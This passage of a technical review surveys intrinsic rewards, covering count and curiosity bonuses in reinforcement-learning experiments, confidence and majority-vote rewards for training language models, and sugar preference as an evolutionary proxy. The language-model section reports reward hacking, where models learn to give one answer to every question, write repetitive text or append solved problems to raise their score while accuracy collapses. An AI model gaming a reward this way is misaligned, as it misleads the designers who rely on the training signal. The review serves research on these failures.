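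Bellemare and colleagues tested the method in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, which reached about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side.

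Bellemare and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of density models, 1/√N̂ is never smaller than the information the model gains from the screen. They argued that an agent with this bonus should explore at least as much as one rewarded for the information it gains at each step. But the model gains information about how often screens appear, which may have little to do with how the world works.

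### Why a planner prefers the display

The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues separates the two kinds of information. Its alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the user makes a permanent choice to inspect or play. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank, while playing keeps the display active without revealing whether the alarm will ring. Afterwards, readings from the display alternate with readings from the alarm.

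Each observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3. A blank display and a silent alarm both give 0, and a ring gives 1. In play mode, one button makes the display show 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other makes it show 2 or 3. The user knows these odds in advance, so they learn nothing from the display.

With a count bonus, the user earns 1/√k for the *k*th appearance of a label, which adds up to about 2√n after *n* appearances. A user who inspects sees almost nothing but zeros, and so earns about 2√H over *H* steps. The startup label and a possible ring can add at most 2 to this. A user who plays and always presses the button for 2 or 3 sees 0 about half the time and each of the other two labels about a quarter of the time. The total is about

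2√(H/2) + 2√(H/4) + 2√(H/4) ≈ 3.4√H.

Over 64 steps, more exact averages are about 24 for this way of playing and 16 for inspecting. Over 1,000 steps, they are 104 and 63. This fits Viteri and colleagues' result for scoring periods of at least 64 steps, though the researchers note that 64 is a convenient bound, not the lowest possible one.

The preference begins much earlier. Over a single step, both choices earn 1. Over two steps, inspecting earns 1.93 on average, because the blank display repeats the startup label a quarter of the time. Playing earns 2, because the user can always press the button whose labels have not yet appeared.

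A small extension shows how this could harm a designer. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for correctly stating, right after startup, whether the alarm will ever ring, and adds the count bonus with a weight of 0.1. Viteri and colleagues assume an even chance that it will, so a user who inspects scores 1 point and a user who plays averages 0.5. A planner that looks two steps ahead inspects, because playing would add only 0.007 in bonuses. A planner that looks 64 steps ahead plays, because it gains at least 0.8 in bonuses and loses only 0.5. Without the bonus it would have inspected, so by the earlier definition the bonus has failed. (It does the short-sighted planner no good in this example either, only no harm.)

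The early deadline matters because Viteri and colleagues assume that, if the alarm rings at all, each further delay is half as likely as the one before. After 31 silent readings, the chance that the alarm will still ring is about one in two billion, so a user who plays is, on average, almost as well informed as one who inspects.

### Which rewards lead to exploration

Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by a stricter standard than average knowledge. They compare policies by whether a randomised procedure can turn the history collected under one into an imitation of the history another would have produced. The procedure must work in every possible world without being told which one is real. The imitation must reach any required accuracy, but the agent may take as long as it likes to collect its history.

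A user who inspected can imitate a session with the display by tossing coins, but a user who played can only guess the answer given at startup, because the alarm might still ring after any period of silence. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration, and a reward fails if a policy that maximises it does not always inspect.

| Reward | Result with the alarm machine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
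| Count bonus, over 64 steps or more | Fails | The display produces more labels |
| Surprise at the next observation | Fails | The display stays unpredictable |
| *Empowerment*, the agent's influence on a future observation | Fails | Only an active display responds to the buttons |
| Information gain | Passes | The display reveals nothing about the alarm |
| Squared change in beliefs | Passes | The display reveals nothing about the alarm |
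| Absolute change in beliefs | Passes | The display reveals nothing about the alarm |

The results for surprise and for the three belief-based rewards hold for any discount factor below 1. The reward for absolute change in beliefs fails in the separate four-bit example, where it favors learning three bits slowly over learning four at once.

Even information gain passes only if the agent discounts future reward. Without discounting, every policy earns exactly 2 bits over an endless life, because watching the alarm eventually brings the average uncertainty to zero, so inspecting has no advantage. The count bonus also stops distinguishing between policies in this limit, since every total is infinite.

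Viteri and colleagues built other small worlds where three more rewards fail, which are meant to keep actions and outcomes varied, visit states evenly and learn distinguishable skills. With the reward for visiting states evenly, for example, every optimal policy goes to a randomly chosen state and stays there, although another action would have revealed how the world works. The researchers also define a score that always increases when exploration strictly improves, but prove that no algorithm can calculate it in general.

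These results concern policies that maximise the reward exactly. A learning agent may never find such a policy, and may gather useful evidence while it searches.

### Bonuses that fade slowly and bonuses that never run out

The count bonus in the alarm machine fades, but slowly enough that a far-sighted planner can still collect a large total. After 1,000 steps, the user has seen labels 2 and 3 about 250 times each, and another sighting earns 0.06.

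A designer can estimate how long the distraction will last. If the task offers an extra reward of δ per step for doing something else, the bonus for an action outweighs that reward until the agent has tried the action about (β/δ)² times. With β at 0.05 and δ at 0.001, that takes 2,500 tries. Halving β cuts this to 625. A bonus of β/n would fall below δ after only 50 tries, but Kolter and Ng proved that bonuses fading this fast can leave an agent short of the best behaviour indefinitely in some worlds.

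The total bonus also depends on how many different things the agent can see. If it divides *n* observations evenly among *k* labels, it earns about 2β√(nk), so quadrupling the labels doubles the total. At the extreme, every observation is new and the agent earns the full bonus at every step. The photographs that Mavor-Parker and colleagues added to Mario worked in roughly this way, and with a steady supply of new images, the bonus does not fade over time.

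Some rewards never run out, even in a small world. In the alarm machine, an active display earns a surprise reward of 1 bit per reading for as long as it runs, because each reading is always equally likely to be either colour. The foraging agents' recency bonus for a place recovers whenever the agent stays away for long enough. *Episodic* bonuses restart with each attempt at a task, because they count only the visits in that attempt. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) cites evidence that episodic bonuses matter more than lifelong counts in worlds whose layout changes with every attempt.

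If the bonus is based on a lifelong count in a small world, better planning helps the agent collect the remaining bonus more efficiently and so use it up sooner. If the bonus renews itself, a planner that finds a good cycle can repeat it forever. More experience would eventually solve the first problem but not the second.

### Early gains in Atari games

Most of the experimental evidence about novelty bonuses comes from games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. A standard collection of about 60 games lets researchers train the same agent on many tasks. The scores reported here are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between agents with and without a bonus are still useful.

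Montezuma's Revenge was the best-known test because its rewards are rare and its rooms are full of deadly traps. Most published agents had scored close to zero and seen few of the 24 rooms in the first level. With the pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. In one run, it was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus also helped the agent progress quickly in Venture, another game with rare rewards.

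The researchers then trained a different kind of agent on 60 games. It failed to score at least 50 percent better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. The typical improvement was slight, but the agent did much better with the bonus in at least a quarter of the games. This would be expected if the bonus mainly helps where the agent would otherwise find almost nothing.

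Burda and colleagues went further and trained agents on 48 Atari games with prediction-error curiosity as their only reward, using the score only to evaluate them. The agent with learned features outscored random play in 75 percent of the games, and the agent with random features did so in 70 percent. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict. Losing the last life restores a wall of bricks that the agent has already seen many times, so the agent learned to stay alive.

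In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues explain that either the score in these games has little to do with exploring or the agent failed to explore efficiently. They suggest that curiosity works as well as it does because game designers arrange new sights and challenges to lead players through a game. If so, the 75 percent figure may be due more to how games are designed than to curiosity itself, and designers of other tasks should not count on similar results.

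Random play is also a weak standard. Beating it shows that curiosity is better than nothing, but a designer usually has a task reward as well. In a preliminary comparison on five games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues found that adding curiosity to the game score improved results in four.

### A stronger learner in the same games

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) compared four bonuses by adding each to the same agent, Rainbow. Rainbow is a stronger learner than DQN, the value-learning agent used in earlier work, and combines several improvements to it. The researchers trained Rainbow for 200 million frames with each of two kinds of pseudo-count, random network distillation, and Pathak and colleagues' curiosity. For comparison, they also trained it with epsilon-greedy exploration and no bonus.

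In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses still made a large difference. Agents using pseudo-counts or random network distillation each averaged close to 5,000 points, while the agent without a bonus did poorly. Each bonus also did better with Rainbow than in its original paper at the same amount of training, so in this game the stronger learner made better use of the bonus.

The result was different in six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. The agent without a bonus did about as well as the agents with one, and in Gravitar it beat them all by a wide margin. In Venture, one of the six, a pseudo-count bonus had clearly helped the weaker agent used by Bellemare and colleagues. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that these games were classed as hard because DQN could not learn them with epsilon-greedy exploration, and that stronger agents could.

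The change in Venture is the Atari result that comes closest to showing that a bonus can become unnecessary as an agent improves. But it comes from comparing two studies that differed in more than the learner. Ali Taïga and colleagues made the game sometimes repeat the previous action, and left out a change to the learning rule that Bellemare and colleagues had used. They also tuned the bonus weights on Montezuma's Revenge, so the poor results in Gravitar may partly reflect a weight that suited another game. A direct test would tune a bonus on DQN in one game, then give Rainbow the same bonus in that game.

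Extending training to a billion frames in the hard games helped none of the methods and did not restore the advantage.

### Easier games with the same learner

Ali Taïga and colleagues also ran the bonuses on the rest of the collection, where points are often easy to find. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few games and lowered them by about as much in others. Four of the games in a standard set of five are easy, and one of the pseudo-count methods did worse than no bonus on all of these except Seaquest. Random network distillation and Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus only matched the agent without a bonus on these four games.

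The weights may have suited other games poorly because the researchers had chosen them for the hardest game, which calls for unusually strong exploration. They therefore retuned one pseudo-count bonus and random network distillation on five other games, most of them easy. Scores improved in those five but not in other easy games. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues had called the bonuses generally detrimental in easy games.

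These comparisons keep the agent fixed and change the game, so they do not show what happens when an agent improves. They are still relevant because whether a game is easy depends on the agent. Once a learner can score in Venture without a bonus, Venture is an easy game for that learner, and results from other easy games suggest what to expect. But the analogy is loose, because a game may be easy only because its rewards are frequent. Frequent rewards could outweigh a bonus, while a stronger agent's rare rewards would not.

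Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, explain the losses by looking at what the agent maximises. With task reward r_E and bonus r_I, it maximises

r_E + λ r_I,

and the behaviour that maximises this sum need not maximise r_E. To demonstrate this, they built a map with a goal at the top that gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there. Along a corridor at the bottom, they placed coloured dots in new random positions at the start of each attempt. With random network distillation, the agent was drawn to the corridor and earned less than an agent without a bonus. Because the dots keep moving, this bonus renews itself, so the example does not show whether one that merely fades slowly would cause the same loss.

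Chen and colleagues tested the random network distillation bonus on 61 Atari games with a different learning algorithm. They estimated a 49 percent chance (confidence interval 46 to 52 percent) that the agent with the bonus would outscore the agent without it. The bonus did make a great difference in a few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

No single weight for the bonus worked well in every game. Making the bonus about as large as the score reward improved results substantially in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge. Researchers class James Bond as easy to explore, yet a bonus larger than the score reward worked better there than a very small one. This suggests that a designer cannot reliably choose the weight based on how difficult a task appears. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, EIPO, that adjusts the weight during training.

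### How a bonus changes behaviour

Agents with similar scores can behave very differently, so in *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) recorded where agents went as well as how much they scored. They used five maps from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Most were maps that an agent could learn without a bonus, which gave them a baseline of how agents play without one.

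They tested three bonuses: a count bonus of 1/√N, Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus, and an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions unpredictable. For each combination of map and bonus, they chose a separate weight for the bonus and trained ten agents. They also tested each bonus with a correction meant to stop it from changing which behaviour is best.

The agents had to fetch a key and open a door on two maps of different sizes. On the smaller map, two of the ten agents without a bonus failed to learn the task, and the ten averaged a score of 0.78. With the count bonus, all ten learned it, and sooner, scoring about 0.95. On the larger map, no agent learned the task without a bonus, but four of ten did with the count bonus, and six of ten did when the researchers added the correction. Because the two maps have the same rules, this is fairly clean evidence that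 the bonus helps more when the search is harder.

On a map of four connected rooms with a random start and goal, all three bonuses lowered the average score, the count bonus only slightly. Agents with bonuses did not cover noticeably more of the map. Those with the entropy or curiosity bonus spent much of their early training in or near their starting room. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the bonuses probably distracted the agents from finding the goal.

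To measure how much behaviour had changed, the researchers compared the share of time each trained agent spent in each square with the share an agent without a bonus spent there, then added up the absolute differences. A result of 0 means the two agents divided their time identically, and 2 means they never used the same squares.

| Map | Count bonus | Entropy bonus | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
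| Key and door, small | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Empty room | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Four rooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Red and blue doors | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Halving each figure gives the share of time that the agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other. On the four-room map, that share is 31 percent with the count bonus and 42 percent with the entropy bonus.

Different behaviour was sometimes better. In the empty room, the agent without a bonus often took unnecessary turns, while the agent with the entropy bonus kept closer to the best route. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that bonuses brought the final behaviour closer to the best possible in most of their tests, and that longer training might have closed the gap.

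Some of the measured change may also have causes other than the bonuses. The largest figure, 0.99, came from an entropy bonus with a weight of one millionth, which seems too small to change the behavior of an agent with a task reward of up to 1. Two agents trained without a bonus would differ somewhat, and the study does not measure by how much.

Kayal and colleagues, whose design Villalobos-Arias and colleagues adapted, varied what the agent could see. When the agent received a simple code for each nearby square, the count bonus led to better exploration than the other three intrinsic rewards they tested. When the agent received colour images, the researchers had to group similar images before counting them, and the count bonus did much worse. The entropy bonus's performance dropped less, since it depends on the agent's choices and not on counts of what it has seen. A designer who replaces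 an agent's simple sensors with a camera may therefore need a new bonus, even though the camera provides more detail.

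## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Some researchers train language models with an intrinsic reward that is larger the more certain the model is of its own answer. This is the opposite of a novelty bonus, which rewards an agent for encountering unfamiliar things. Training on confidence often improves a model within a few dozen updates, but continuing can leave the model worse than it was at the start.

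A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one according to those probabilities. To train a model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, a designer usually has it write several responses to each question and scores the final answers against an answer key. The training algorithm then makes responses that score above the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.

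The designer wants correct answers, but answer keys are expensive and many questions have none. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a measure of the model's own confidence. They reasoned that models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar problems, and that confident responses are more often right.

### Rewards for certainty and agreement

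Suppose a response has *T* tokens. Let p_t be the model's probabilities at step *t*, y_t the token it picked, and *U* the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. *H* is entropy, and *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, as in the formulas for curiosity. Four common rewards are

trajectory-level reward = (1/T) × Σ log p_t(y_t)

token-level reward = −(1/T) × Σ H(p_t)

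self-certainty = (1/T) × Σ D(U, p_t)

majority-vote reward = 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0.

The trajectory-level reward is high when the model picks tokens to which it assigned high probability. The token-level reward and self-certainty are high when the model concentrates probability on a few tokens at each step, whichever token it picks. Self-certainty gives more weight to how little probability the unlikely tokens receive. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answers.

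Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" five times. The correct answer is 408. To simplify the arithmetic, the table counts only the token that decides each answer and assumes a four-token vocabulary in which the three tokens the model did not pick are equally likely.

| Answer | Probability of the chosen token | Majority vote | Trajectory-level | Token-level | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
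| 408 | 0.97 | 1 | −0.03 | −0.17 | 2.08 |
| 408 | 0.91 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.40 | 1.27 |
| 408 | 0.70 | 1 | −0.36 | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 398 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.29 | 1.56 |
| 418 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.60 | −1.18 | 0.19 |
| Average | | 0.6 | −0.23 | −0.60 | 1.10 |

The majority vote makes all three correct responses more likely. The other three rewards make the confident wrong answer, 398, more likely because it scores above average, and make the hesitant correct response less likely. But if two of the correct responses had given 398 instead, the majority vote would have rewarded 398 and penalised the remaining correct response.

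### How the same reward helps and harms

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated majority votes do to a model's answer to a single question. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer. If the model fully adapted to one round of votes, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the model as it was before that round. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 60 percent rises to 80, 92 and then 97 percent. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 1 if every update raises it and the majority answer never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. Neither proof depends on whether the answer is correct.

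Rewarding a model for its own confidence helps if the model usually, but not always, gets the right answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a question has only two possible answers, the majority of a very large sample is right if each response has more than a 50 percent chance of being right, and wrong if it has less. Suppose a model faces 100 such questions and is right 60 percent of the time on 70 of them and 30 percent of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 51 percent. If training makes it always give its likelier answer, accuracy rises to 70 percent.

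The training that produces this gain also makes the model's answers less varied. On the 30 harder questions, ten attempts would include a correct answer 97 percent of the time before training and never afterward.

This calculation predicts that accuracy will rise and then level off, but in many experiments it falls. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can get the highest possible majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question. Early in training, a model can earn more reward by getting better at the questions it nearly knows. After that, giving the same answer every time may be easier than learning to solve the remaining questions.

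### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition maths problems. They tested it on maths and on programming, which this training did not include. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Answer key | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
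| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about programs) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

In maths, the rewards without an answer key did nearly as well as the key, and in programming self-certainty did better than the key. After ten updates, the model trained on self-certainty had reached 81.1 percent on GSM8K and 61.8 percent on MATH500, ahead of the model trained with the key. By the end of training, the self-certainty model's scores had fallen slightly and the other model had overtaken it.

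Much of an early gain can come from presenting answers properly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained the same model without a key and sorted its MATH500 responses by answer and format. Correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 in 20 updates. Counting correct answers in any format, the total went from 291 to 289, so the model had not become better at solving the problems. By update 40, the total had fallen to 261. (The paper gives 235, but seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

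In one of their examples, rewarding confidence first helped a slightly smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and then harmed it. The model had to find the remainder when one polynomial is divided by another. Before training, it found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with the token-level reward, it gave the correct answer concisely. After 80, it added the *x* terms incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, became rarer during training with self-certainty.

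### Later decline

Shafayat and colleagues used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already had extra training in mathematics. With two of the training sets, it did about as well on new problems as a model trained with the answer key. With a harder set of about 17,000 problems, DAPO, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75 percent of the final accuracy reached with the key. Accuracy then collapsed while the majority-vote reward jumped, because the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training with the key continued to improve accuracy, so the majority-vote reward had failed by the earlier criterion.

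He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent this. They tried five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and varied the number of responses per question, the randomness of the responses and other settings. Nearly every combination eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

The form of the collapse depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities, the model learned to write very short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token response scores 0.90 and a 100-token response scores 0.37. The token-level and trajectory-level rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so raises the average certainty. The decline was slower with self-certainty and majority-vote rewards.

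He and colleagues suggest that averaging over response length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, used four confidence rewards that all included this averaging to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to write programs. Its responses still shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. With the token-level reward, its score on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6 percent after 30 updates. With self-certainty, the score had fallen to 9.3 percent by update 200. A model rewarded for passing tests reached 15.4 percent at update 100 and still wrote about 5,300 tokens per response.

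Two of these researchers also worked on the original self-certainty study, which reported stable training. That study's shorter training runs may explain much of the difference.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, which produces an *instruct* model. Zhang and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward to train both versions of Qwen2.5-3B and a smaller base model specialised in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500.

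| Model | Start | 20 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The instruct model already followed the required format, so it had little to gain from more confidence, and it got worse from the start. The maths model was still improving when the experiment ended.

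Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between base and instruct models to the base model's higher entropy, meaning it was less certain at first. To test this, they mixed the two models' weights in different proportions and trained each mixture. A mixture with 15 percent instruct weights still improved considerably, while one with 20 percent hardly improved.

He and colleagues found that high initial entropy did not protect a model from collapse. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions that developers had trained further on example responses. The base models had higher entropy but collapsed sooner. Entropy may therefore indicate how much a model can gain quickly from added confidence, but not how long the gain will last.

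Instruct models are not always more fragile than base models. When He and colleagues trained four kinds of Llama model with majority votes, the base model failed first, after about 40 updates, and the instruct model lasted longest.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that what a model had learned beforehand made a large difference. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, and majority votes brought lasting gains only in models specialised in mathematics. They then took a Llama model that had not previously benefited and trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions that included the reasoning. Training with majority votes then improved it substantially, but not when the solutions left out the reasoning.

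### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Each update combines many questions, so majority votes may reinforce errors less than an analysis of a single question suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that wrong votes mostly cancel out. Each question's vote pushes the model's weights in some direction. If 100 wrong votes push in unrelated directions, their combined effect is only about 10 times that of one vote, rather than the 100 times it would be if they all pushed in the same direction. Correct votes do share a direction, so they dominate in a large enough batch.

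Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the updates from majority votes pointed the same way as those from an answer key, within the margin of error. For one model, the majority was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions in the first batch. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those, according to a calculation that holds for small steps.

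An experiment by He and colleagues supports this. They trained a model on 32 questions chosen so that nearly all its majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on two other sets of maths problems. The calculation for a single question can therefore be too pessimistic, because what a model learns from one question can correct its answer to another.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this argument. Wrong votes add up if they share a direction, as they might with a common misconception or with questions that the model sees repeatedly. Giving one answer to every question would be such a shared error, so the cancellation in their experiments is compatible with the later collapse in other experiments. Their model trained with the answer key also finished ahead of the one trained with majority votes.

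### Ways to prevent the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their correct answers to find when accuracy peaked during training. Accuracy on other tests was close to its peak at the same point. Early stopping requires a small number of problems with known answers, and it preserves the early gain without increasing it.

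Another remedy is to collect the majority answers once, from the original model, and use them as a fixed answer key. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, this made training much more stable and worked about as well as updating the votes. But when Zhao and colleagues used the original model to score confidence throughout training, training failed. After about 100 updates, the model learned to add an already solved problem to its response, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. The results probably differ because a fixed answer key still rewards the model for its answer to the question, whereas a confidence score can be high for any text that is easy to predict.

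The evidence suggests that easier questions work better than harder ones. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of the DAPO problems and saw no collapse in three passes through them. The model performed about as well as one trained on the full set with the answer key. They could identify the easy problems without the key by measuring how often the model's answers agreed.

Small sets of questions are also safer. In 600-update training runs by He and colleagues, the model remained stable on sets of 128 questions or fewer and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. With a small set, the model soon settles on one answer to each question. All its responses to a question then earn the same reward, so there is nothing left to reinforce. In this respect the majority-vote reward resembles the curiosity rewards that fade as a model improves. A large set keeps supplying questions that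 the model still answers inconsistently.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) tries to make agreement harder to fake by comparing answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it. In three Qwen models, the accuracy of the votes remained stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) combines majority votes with a reward for novelty to preserve variety.

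Most of the evidence for mixing in checked answers is indirect. Zhao and colleagues proposed combining the two rewards but left this to future work. Rahman and colleagues replaced part of an answer key with the model's most common wrong answers. In most settings, results stayed close to those with a clean key when up to 30 percent of the answers were wrong, and for Qwen models in maths and science they did so at up to 70 percent. This suggests that a partly reliable key can be enough, though the errors in this key stayed fixed, while those of a majority vote can change during training.

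Jin and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty and then switched to rewards for passing tests. The model did not do significantly better than one rewarded for passing tests from the start.

### Capability, training time or difficulty

Longer training has the most direct evidence as a cause of the decline, because accuracy rises and then falls while the questions and the reward stay the same. But the number of updates cannot be the whole explanation. He and colleagues trained on small and large sets of questions for the same 600 updates, and only the large sets led to collapse. In another comparison, only the two largest sets led to collapse after one pass. That result is harder to interpret, because one pass through a larger set also means more updates.

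Shafayat and colleagues' test with easy questions is good evidence that difficulty matters, because they used the same model throughout. However, choosing questions that a model answers consistently also selects questions on which its majority answer is more likely to be right. The test therefore made the questions easier and the reward more reliable at the same time.

The evidence on whether more capable models collapse sooner is mixed. In He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters collapsed about 40 updates before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. The larger models probably found the same questions easier, so difficulty alone does not explain their earlier collapse. He and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt faster to errors in the reward. But newer models and models with more mathematical training,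 which are also more capable, usually lasted longer before collapsing.

The same model can also have different outcomes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B collapsed when Jin and colleagues rewarded it for confidence in programming, but remained stable when He and colleagues trained it on maths with majority votes.

The failures therefore seem to depend most on how well a model's confidence predicts correctness on the questions it is given. This relationship can improve as the model learns more about the subject and weaken as the questions get harder. Training on the confidence reward can destroy it. It can also break down when a model is trained with an answer key. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded for correct answers eventually became more confident at critical tokens in its wrong responses than in its right ones. A designer who improves a model with an answer key and then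 switches to a confidence reward could therefore be starting with confidence that predicts correctness less well than it did before.

He and colleagues propose a short trial to measure how long a model can learn from majority votes. They train it with settings that speed up the collapse, and count the updates until fewer than 1 percent of the rewards match those from an answer key. Seven models lasted between 14 and 195 updates, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training with a key. The definition of collapse depends on correct answers, although the researchers say that the trial needs none.

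## The human taste for sugar

Programmers chose the rewards in most of the cases so far. Evolution has a similar effect without deliberate choice, because genes that build useful pleasures and pains spread when their carriers leave more descendants. Here the designer's objective is reproductive success, and the pleasure of eating something sweet is part of the agent reward. That pleasure used to lead people to food they needed, but today it leads many to eat more sugar than is good for them. Some writers on AI see this as a warning about goals that stop working when the agents that have them become more capable.

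### How sweetness works as a reward

Sugar activates a receptor on the tongue made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Nerves carry the signal to the brain, which produces pleasure and releases dopamine, a chemical that helps an animal learn which actions to repeat. A slower signal comes from cells in the gut that detect sugar. Mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sugar water to plain water, probably because of this second signal. Sweeteners such as sucralose activate the receptor on the tongue but provide almost no energy.

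Humans are born liking sugar. Newborns relax their faces and suck when they taste sugar water, and grimace at bitter liquids, before they have had much chance to learn what is food. Adults generally have a weaker preference for sweetness than children, according to the review *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*. Cats eat almost nothing but meat and have lost a working sweet receptor, which suggests that the taste persists mainly in animals that benefit from it.

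In *Consuming Gymnema sylvestre Reduces the Desire for High-Sugar Sweet Foods*, researchers gave people a mint containing a plant extract that temporarily suppresses sweet taste. They then found sugary foods less pleasant and wanted them less. The effect was larger in people who said they had a sweet tooth.

A forager who knows nothing about calories can use sweetness as a guide to energy, because ripe fruit and honey have both. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why people evolved to want sweetness rather than nutrition itself. Wanting nutrition would have required genes for a concept of health, for knowing which tastes and smells go with healthy food, and for connecting that knowledge to desire. It was much easier for natural selection to connect the taste of sugar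 to an existing reward system. Our ancestors also had to eat long before they were clever enough to understand why.

### Evolution as a designer of tastes

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) modeled this idea mathematically in *Information, evolution and utility*. They asked why people want anything other than descendants, since only descendants count in evolution. They answered that people cannot work out well enough how their actions affect reproduction.

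In the model, a person can eat or refuse some food. They survive long enough to reproduce with probability *p* if they eat and *q* if they refuse. Both probabilities depend on circumstances, such as how hard the food is to reach and whether famine is near. The person sees a signal about each probability, *s_p* and *s_q*, and uses a rule φ to convert each signal into an estimate.

The person has to use the same rule for every signal, even if one is much more reliable than another. This restriction represents how little detailed knowledge evolution can build into a brain. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that random mutation can easily strengthen or weaken the sex drive, but it can hardly produce a person born knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 percent chance of leading to a successful birth.

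Evolution can, however, adjust two rewards: one for surviving to reproduce, which the model sets at 1, and one for the act of eating, *y*. The person eats if

y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q).

With *y* = 0, the person is pursuing the plain objective. Let Δ = *p* − *q* be the true advantage of eating, and δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q) the advantage as the person estimates it. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true advantage on average, and prove that the best *y* satisfies

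E[ Δ | δ = −y ] = 0.

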